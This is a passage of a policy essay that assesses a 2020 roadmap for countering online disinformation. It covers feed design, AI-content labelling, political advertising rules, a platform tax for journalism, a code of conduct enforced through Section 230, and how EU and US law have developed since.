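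The evidence is less favorable to the proposal to switch off algorithmic recommendation by default. In a 2020 experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Facebook users a chronological feed. These users saw more content from moderate friends and less uncivil content, but also more political and untrustworthy content, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Bagchi and colleagues object that the emergency changes had left unusually little untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed during the experiment, which made the algorithm look better than it normally would. The changes could explain much of the difference, though not necessarily all of it.

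In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to five years of Italian political and news posts on Twitter and simulated the same change. A chronological feed spread users' attention over more sources and made audiences overlap more, but modestly reduced engagement. Accuracy prompts did not change the separation between audiences. The model does not measure whether posts are true, so a chronological default could plausibly weaken echo chambers while exposing users to more false posts.

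A design change may work as intended without changing opinions. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found that reducing exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent for several months had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of them. Light patterns are easier to justify as consumer protection, since people can reasonably want to know who is behind a story whether or not the answer changes their vote.

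Some of these proposals are law in the EU, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. The EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive interface design on platforms and, as Pisani and colleagues note, requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Users have to choose that feed, whereas the roadmap would have made it the default.

### Labels for AI-generated media

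The roadmap's proposal to label altered video has made more progress. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, with a short grace period for systems already on the market. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic imitation of real people or events, must disclose that it is artificial. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

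The United States has no general federal requirement to mark AI-generated content. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. From 2027, large platforms in the state must also show users the embedded information about a file's origin.

These laws are narrower than the roadmap's proposal in that they cover only AI, and much deceptive editing is done without it. The doctored photograph of Greta Thunberg with George Soros was made before image generators were common, and an equally crude fake made by hand today would still not need a label.

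### Political advertising in the United States

The Honest Ads Act, first introduced in 2017, would extend the disclosure duties of American broadcasters to digital platforms with at least 50 million monthly users. For each political advertisement, including any about a single issue, a platform would have to publish the audience targeted, the number of views, the dates and times it ran, the rate charged and the buyer's contact details.

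Kornbluh and Goodman regarded the bill as a minimum. The large platforms already kept voluntary archives, but these were unreliable. Google's, for example, had understated the British Labour Party's spending by a factor of a thousand. The roadmap proposed archives that outsiders could search and sort automatically, and that included posts by influencers paid by a campaign.

It also asked platforms to verify who was really paying for political ads, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. In 2016 a group called Secure America Now showed voters in North Carolina mock travel videos in which Paris and Berlin were under Sharia law. Voters could not have learned who funded the videos from a label with the group's name, because as a charity it could keep its donors secret. The public found out that the billionaire Robert Mercer had funded the group only because its accountants made a mistake.

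Other proposals would limit ad targeting. Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the Federal Election Commission, suggested that campaigns should target areas no smaller than one level below the constituency, so a presidential campaign could choose states but not neighbourhoods. Others suggested a minimum audience of 50,000 people. The roadmap would also require platforms to get users' permission before using their political views, known or inferred, to target advertisements.

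Kornbluh and Goodman thought a government limit might violate the First Amendment, which protects political speech, although some lawyers thought it would be constitutional if it covered all advertising. They also thought it could hurt small campaigns, which use cheap, narrowly targeted advertisements to find donors. They therefore borrowed another broadcasting rule, under which candidates pay the lowest rate the station charges. Platforms would offer opposing candidates the same reach at the same price, with discounts for advertisements that went to a wide audience.

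These proposals might not have stopped the anti-vaccine advertisement that Children's Health Defense ran for nine days in November 2019, at about two cents per appearance. Facebook's public archive let the initiative find the advertisement and see who had viewed it, which supports the case for archives. But the archive didn't stop the advertisement, and the sponsor was not hidden. Weintraub's limit would not have applied, because the group was not a candidate with a constituency. A minimum audience size might not have helped either, because it restricts the group an advertiser selects, and a small budget reaches only part of that group. Even a rule on political or vaccine advertising might not have covered the advertisement, because it left the subject of vaccines to the website it linked to.

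Congress has not passed the Honest Ads Act. Senator Mark Warner's office announced the bill's reintroduction, with Republican Lindsey Graham as a co-sponsor, in *Warner, Klobuchar, Graham Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Transparency and Accountability* (2023). That version, U.S. Congress' *Honest Ads Act* (2023), went to the Senate Rules Committee, then chaired by the bill's lead sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In 2022 the Federal Election Commission adopted a narrower rule that requires a "paid for by" notice on many paid online political advertisements but does not require a public archive. Any further disclosure still depends largely on the companies.

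### The European rules and the platforms' withdrawal

The EU has enacted much of what the roadmap proposed. Its regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a notice stating who sponsored it, who controls the sponsor, how much was spent and where the money came from. Advertisers may target people only with data those people supplied and specifically agreed to have used for political advertising. They may not profile anyone by political opinion, even with consent, which is stricter than the opt-in Kornbluh and Goodman suggested.

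Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties", and it stopped carrying such advertisements on 6 October 2025. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), the German journalist Ingo Dachwitz calls the withdrawal a calculated move by companies that did not want to follow the rules. Both accounts can be true, since the companies may have found the rules burdensome and also withdrawn to get them changed.

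The ban has not stopped all political advertising. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found that Irish politicians were still advertising in September. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) reports systematic failures to enforce the rules on political advertising during Hungary's election in April.

Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that the rules mostly hurt the political centre. In the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election, parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online advertisements. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 per cent of that spending. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each spent about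 five times as much. The group concludes that the disappearance of paid advertising probably helped shape the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, though the spending figures do not show how many votes the advertising was worth.

Its criticism of the law's design is more persuasive. Paid advertisements were among the few campaign messages with a named sponsor and a public record. When they disappear, campaigning moves to influencers and ordinary posts, where disclosure is weaker. Who Targets Me believes that a law limited to transparency and verification would have kept the companies in the market. If so, the roadmap's proposals conflict, because limits on targeting can drive out the advertisements that the disclosure rules were meant to expose.

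The EU is still building its common archive of political ads. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reported that a pilot would open for voluntary use on 12 October 2026. On 4 November, the responsible commissioner met companies and other interested groups to discuss how to make compliance easier, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

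### A tax to pay for news

Labels and disclosure rules cannot replace the reporting lost when a local newspaper closes, so Kornbluh and Goodman proposed a tax on platforms' advertising revenue to fund journalism. They modelled it on Superfund, the US programme that taxed polluting industries to pay for cleaning up toxic waste. The tax was also meant to make it more expensive to run a business based on personal data and viral content. These aims conflict somewhat, because the tax would raise less money if it shrank the business. The roadmap contains no proposed rate or revenue estimate.

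The money would pay for a "PBS of the Internet", named after the American public television network. It would fund local reporting, fact-checkers, voting information and media literacy. It would also build non-commercial search and curation tools, cloud storage and data archives, which libraries, universities and public broadcasters could use instead of Amazon's or Google's. Kornbluh and Goodman compared this infrastructure to the transmitters and satellite links that public money had provided for broadcasting. New Jersey was already trying a small version, with $2 million for a non-profit that supports local news.

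Congress would have to create the tax, and someone would have to choose the recipients. The roadmap suggests leaving that choice to an independent non-profit, or to citizens, who could give vouchers to news organisations they liked. Either way, it says, eligibility could depend on journalistic practices such as publishing corrections and separating news from opinion, "possibly relying on" raters such as NewsGuard.

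Using ratings to decide which outlets get public money is the weakest part of the plan, because an outlet cannot ignore such a rating the way a reader can ignore one on a browser extension. Fox News would have qualified in 2020 if the fund used NewsGuard's overall score, but not if it used the test of responsible presentation. Excluding Fox would probably have led half the country to see the fund as a subsidy for the other side. Some of the criteria are factual, such as whether a site names its owners, but deciding whether it repeatedly publishes falsehoods requires a judgement about content, which the roadmap was meant to keep away from government. Officials can also put pressure on the rater, as the government later did with NewsGuard. A fund would be safer if it used only the factual criteria and left the rest to vouchers, though it would then pay for some bad journalism.

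The roadmap's model for an independent funder was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to more than 1,500 local stations. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the corporation, after President Trump accused public broadcasters of bias. The corporation began to shut down that summer, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Being a private non-profit had protected it from direct orders but not from losing its budget. Congress could also cut off revenue from a dedicated tax by repealing the tax, though that would be harder than cutting off a regular appropriation.

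Maryland passed the first tax on digital advertising in the United States in 2021, with rates of up to 10 per cent for the largest companies, but the revenue goes to schools. Companies have fought the tax in court since then. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not forbid them to itemise it on customers' bills, which makes it easier to blame the state for higher prices. California came closer to the roadmap's idea in 2024, when its Senate passed a bill to tax large platforms and use the proceeds to help newsrooms employ journalists. Legislators dropped the bill after Google agreed to contribute to a news fund instead. Abroad, the obstacle is American trade policy. Canada abandoned its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

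## Proposals for holding platforms to account

Most of the roadmap's rules on design and advertising would achieve little unless someone could check that platforms followed them, so Kornbluh and Goodman end with a system of enforcement. It centres on a code of conduct that companies and civil society groups would agree on. The code would cover "practices, not content".

### The argument for a code

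Platforms already regulate speech, because their ranking software determines which posts millions of people see. Kornbluh and Goodman quote the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which told Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook had decided it was "acceptable to regulate speech to increase user engagement". On this view, a law on platforms would apply to a space where companies already control speech.

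The companies' voluntary rules have not worked well. They differ between platforms, and outsiders have struggled to get the data to check them. In April 2018 Facebook promised to share data with the research consortium Social Science One. It delivered the data in February 2020, after the researchers complained publicly of "eternal delays and barriers". Twitter chose two academic teams to study civility on its service, and one never reached an agreement on how to obtain the data.

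Kornbluh and Goodman conclude that the law should make companies adopt common rules about how they operate, publish them and keep to them. They do not want governments to judge content, and they cite a count by Freedom House, which monitors civil liberties, of at least 17 countries that had approved or proposed laws against "fake news" and online manipulation. Saudi Arabia used the fight against fake news to silence dissidents.

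There is good evidence for each premise, but the conclusion holds only if practices can also be separated from content, which depends on what the code contains.

### The code and its regulator

In their summer 2019 essay *Bringing Truth to the Internet*, Kornbluh and Goodman proposed a Digital Democracy Agency with power to make rules on advertising disclosure, fake accounts, appeals and researchers' access to data. They thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was too weak for the job. It had only five full-time technologists and about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security, compared with about 500 at the British data regulator.

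The new agency would be independent of the president and would copy the working methods of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Both features now look less safe, because presidents can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and the Trump administration told the bureau's staff in February 2025 to stop nearly all work.

By March 2020 the agency had become optional and the code was the main proposal. It would work in four steps:

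1. Platforms and civil society groups negotiate a common code.
2. Platforms release data that show whether they comply.
3. A new agency, or an existing one with enough authority, monitors them, publicises failures and enforces the code if necessary.
4. A platform that does not comply may lose its protection under Section 230.

Kornbluh and Goodman divide the work because they think each party would fail alone. In their view, companies put profit first, agencies are slow, civil society groups lack money and data, and courts act only after the harm. To prevent industry capture, they would require the regulator to disclose whom its staff met and restrict former staff from lobbying. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2021) also proposed a digital bureau, possibly within the FTC, to enforce standards that it would develop with the industry.

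The roadmap does not explain who would represent civil society or what would happen if the talks failed. Kornbluh and Goodman mention one such failure, in which privacy advocates and advertisers could not agree on "Do Not Track" rules for web browsing. The threat of losing immunity would give companies a reason to sign a code, though they would still press for a weak one.

### Flight recorders and portable data

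Kornbluh and Goodman want platforms to release records of policy changes, logs of what moderators removed or demoted, traffic figures, and archives of the disinformation campaigns the companies have taken down. Together, these would be the platforms' equivalent of a flight recorder. The public knows the details of Russia's 2016 campaign only because a Senate committee and special counsel Robert Mueller obtained the data.

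The comparison with a flight recorder suits cases where investigators know what they are looking for. It is weaker when people disagree about whether anything went wrong, as they often do after an election. Platform records also contain the private behaviour of millions of people rather than that of one crew.

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, offered a solution to the privacy problem at a 2021 hearing where Kornbluh also testified (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism*, 2022). Under his plan, the FTC and the National Science Foundation would vet independent researchers, and companies would have no say in who got access. The data would not go to a government agency, though the roadmap had left that option open. Persily also expected companies to behave better if they knew someone was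 watching.

Data portability would let users take their contacts to a competing service. Interoperability would let people communicate across services or use another company's software to rank their feeds. The roadmap attributes much of Instagram's early success to tools that let people import their friends from Twitter and Facebook.

An advantage of these proposals is that nobody has to define disinformation. One difficulty is that a user's list of friends is also data about those friends. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that only a small fraction of them had installed. Kornbluh and Goodman left the agency to decide which data belong to a user. Another difficulty is that some people will choose a more partisan feed than the one they have. Portability also conflicts somewhat with the code, since a choice of platforms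 matters less if they all follow the same rules.

### Where practices become content

Under a rough test used by American courts, a law is content-based if officials must examine what a message says to decide whether someone has broken the law. TechFreedom's *HB 770 Testimony* (2023) cites this test against a Montana bill on social media. The table applies it to items in the roadmap's code.

| Item in the code | What an inspector would have to check |
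|---|---|
| Appeals with evidence and written reasons | Whether the user got a hearing and an explanation |
| Limits on experiments on users | What the platform tested and whom it told |
| Voting information at the top of the feed | Whether it appeared |
| Less weight on engagement in recommendations | How the software ranks posts |
| Deference to health bodies on science | Whether posts contradict the experts |
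| No favour for climate disinformation in search results | Whether a page is disinformation |
| Promotion of independent news outlets | Whether an outlet's journalism is good enough |

The first four are practices in the ordinary sense. The other three require a judgement about what someone has said or published.

Deferring to health bodies also carries a risk, though it looks the safest of the three. The roadmap's own example is the World Health Organization, which announced as a "fact" on 28 March 2020, days after the roadmap was published, that COVID-19 was not airborne. It later abandoned that position. In February 2021 Facebook, after consulting health bodies, began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and it stopped that May. Expert bodies are right far more often than the people who contradict them online, but a binding code would spread their occasional mistakes to every large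 platform at once.

The climate rule is modest if "favor" means only that a search engine should not boost false pages. If the rule requires search engines to demote those pages, someone has to separate false claims about warming from unpopular opinions about climate policy. Approved lists of news outlets would again raise the question of how to rate Fox News.

Kornbluh and Goodman could reply that companies make these judgements anyway, and that a regulator would check only whether a company had applied its published rule consistently. That would distinguish the regulator from a ministry of truth, but to check whether a platform had consistently applied a rule against vaccine misinformation, it would still have to read posts and judge whether they broke the rule.

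### Immunity as a bargaining chip

The roadmap puts several of these items in the code because the First Amendment limits what government can do about them directly. Making Section 230 depend on the code would involve the government again. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could withhold altogether. *How Section 230 Enhances the First Amendment* (Goldman 2020) describes Section 230 as an addition to the Constitution's minimum protection for speech. Congress could probably repeal that addition, but this does not mean it could offer it in exchange for control over editorial choices.

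The initiative had published a defence of conditional immunity before the roadmap came out. In *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, Goodman and Whittington (2019) argue that a "quid pro quo" makes regulation effectively optional, because a platform can refuse the extra duties and give up some of its protection. They add that such conditions need not discriminate by viewpoint. There is some precedent for them, since the Supreme Court let Congress require universities that take federal money to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court allowed this because the requirement did not affect the universities' own expression.

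Platforms would have little choice in practice. Goodman and Whittington cite an estimate that defending one Section 230 case through the pretrial exchange of evidence can cost between $100,000 and more than $500,000, and a large platform could face thousands of such cases. The penalty would also be poorly matched to the violation. Kornbluh and Goodman point out that most disinformation is legal, so a platform that lost its immunity would face lawsuits over defamation and other unlawful posts, whichever part of the code it had broken. Without immunity, it might also moderate less. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to reverse that result.

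*Proposals to Reform Section 230* (2021), a survey by the technology think tank ITIF, lists the use of immunity as a "bargaining chip" among the options but recommends targeted reforms for specific harms. In *Public Safety and Disinformation* (2020), Kornbluh and Weiner criticised Senate versions of the idea, under which government agencies would tie immunity to political neutrality or to approved best practices. Under the roadmap, companies and civil society would write the rules instead. But if an agency decides whether a code is good enough to earn immunity, it can withhold approval until the code includes the content rules it wants.

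The most important ruling since then is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), on Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that a platform exercises protected editorial discretion when it compiles a feed by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. The test for the laws' requirement that platforms explain individual moderation decisions is whether it unduly burdens expression.

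*Moody* therefore leaves more room for the code's disclosure rules than for its rules on which posts to promote. The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so a limit on ranking by engagement might survive. The item that lets civil rights groups define hate groups probably would not survive if the government enforced it. Langvardt and Rozenshtein point out in *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases* that First Amendment law treats offensiveness itself as a viewpoint.

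Disclosure rules can also be vulnerable to legal challenge. In September 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law requiring platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to publish traffic figures or removal totals would be easier to defend because companies would not have to take a position on a contested term.

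### #Tech2021 and the Senate

In November 2020 the initiative published *#Tech2021*, a collection of more than a dozen proposals for the incoming Biden administration. They included a bank for green technology, a digital trade agreement and secure digital identities. In the German Marshall Fund's *GMF Digital Releases Collection of Immediate Tech Reforms* (2020), Kornbluh stressed that the ideas "do not require new federal agencies".

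Her own contribution, the German Marshall Fund's *Protecting Democracy and Public Health from Online Disinformation*, kept advertising disclosure and public funding for news but left out the agency, the code and Section 230. It added "circuit breakers", which pause a fast-spreading post until a person has checked it against the platform's rules. Her example was a video that promoted hydroxychloroquine as a miracle cure for the coronavirus and got 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours before the platforms removed it. She probably left the code out for tactical reasons, since the collection was meant for quick action and the code reappeared within a year.

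*Karen Kornbluh Written Testimony* (Kornbluh, 2021) had better evidence than the roadmap because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had just released internal company documents. Facebook's researchers had created an account for a fictional conservative mother, Carol Smith, and within days Facebook recommended pages and groups related to the QAnon conspiracy theory to her. In 2016, 64 per cent of new members of extremist groups had joined through Facebook's recommendations. In the "Stop the Steal" groups, 0.3 per cent of members had sent 30 per cent of the invitations. The platform's design therefore helped such groups recruit, but these figures do not measure how many recruits would have found the groups anyway or how many went on to violence.

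The code in her testimony was much narrower than the roadmap's. Platforms would stop automatically recommending groups, introduce circuit breakers and discourage links to sites that consistently permit illegal and terrorist activity. The FTC would treat a breach as a violation of consumer protection law, on the principle that a company deceives its users if it promises to follow a code and then doesn't. Unlike conditional immunity, this would not require a new statute. Someone would still have to decide which topics were dangerous enough for a circuit breaker.

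Kornbluh wrote that where the First Amendment prevents regulators from giving orders, Congress or the FTC could "drive platforms to clean up their acts with watchful oversight and enforcement". Critics could fairly object to this kind of informal pressure, which lawyers call "jawboning". In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the government dislikes. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether those contacts were lawful.

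Several Republican senators at the hearing were sceptical. Ron Johnson asked who could be an "unbiased arbiter of truth" and complained that Facebook had dismantled a support group for people who said vaccines had injured them. James Lankford said conservative and religious groups had found their posts blocked. Mitt Romney said newspapers and television also chase audiences and have political biases. He could not see how government could change social media's algorithms and leave newspapers and television alone.

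Kornbluh agreed that government must not decide what is true. She told Romney that platforms differed from newspapers and broadcasters in disclosure, since newspapers have mastheads and broadcasters must reveal who paid for an advertisement, and he agreed. Her answer was persuasive on transparency, but it did not address his objection to changing the algorithms, and her code would have changed them.

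### The European version

The EU has built a system similar to the roadmap's. Since August 2023, its Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and to pay for independent audits. All but the smallest platforms must explain moderation decisions to the users affected, handle appeals and send their reasons to a public database similar to the decision logs that Kornbluh and Goodman wanted.

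Companies and civil society groups negotiated a code on disinformation that accompanies the Act. Since July 2025 regulators have treated compliance with it as evidence that a platform is managing its risks. Signing is voluntary. Twitter left in 2023, and Google said in January 2025 that it would not add the fact-checks the code envisaged to search results or YouTube. A company that leaves is still bound by the Act and still risks fines of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These fines are better aimed than the loss of immunity because they penalise the breach itself.

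The rules on research data resemble Persily's plan. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that platforms do not publish, and national regulators, not the companies, vet the applicants. That month the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data.

The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X in December 2025. X had sold blue check marks that misled users about who was verified, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers. Kornbluh had made much the same point about check marks to Romney four years earlier. Although the fine was for these practices, Vice President JD Vance had described it beforehand as punishment for "not engaging in censorship". Later in December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over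 what it called efforts to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Act.

The criticism is wrong about this fine but has more force against other parts of the Act. "Systemic risk" is vague, and a company that fears a fine of 6 per cent may delete lawful posts to be safe. Kornbluh and Goodman themselves warned in 2019 that heavy fines have this effect.

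### The United States in 2026

President Trump made the charge of censorship U.S. government policy on his first day back in office, when he signed an order accusing the previous administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. The Stanford Internet Observatory, whose work the roadmap cites, had already shrunk in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas.

The German Marshall Fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy had drawn similar criticism over its Hamilton 68 dashboard. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published emails in which Twitter staff doubted that many of the accounts the dashboard tracked were linked to Russia. The initiative did not run Hamilton 68, but its roadmap adopted the Alliance's proposal that platforms share information about violent extremism with government agencies. People worried about official pressure on speech have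 more reason to oppose this proposal than any other in the roadmap.

Section 230 remains in force, though senators from both parties proposed in December 2025 to repeal it after two years. Courts have made some exceptions to it. In August 2024 a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to rule that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them. If other courts agree, platforms will face more liability for what they promote without having to accept any code. The main new federal duty on platforms concerns content. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, intimate images published without consent.

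Access to platform data has got worse. Rob Portman told the 2021 hearing that he was working with Chris Coons on a bill to open the largest platforms' data to researchers. They announced it that December, but Congress has not passed it. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open mainly to academics and non-profit researchers, who must apply.

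Portability has advanced a little. EU competition law now requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services that request it, though it does not require the same of social media feeds. Bluesky, a competitor of X, lets users choose feeds that other people have designed, which is the kind of choice the roadmap was meant to promote.

An essay in Democracy Journal's *Trump Vs. Democracy* argued that platforms would find it harder to bend their rules for people in power if they were more open about enforcement. Zuckerberg later announced in a video, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, that Meta would drop its American fact-checkers. Trump had threatened to imprison him, and when a reporter asked whether the change was a response to those threats, Trump said "probably". Because Meta announced the change publicly, a disclosure rule would not have prevented it.
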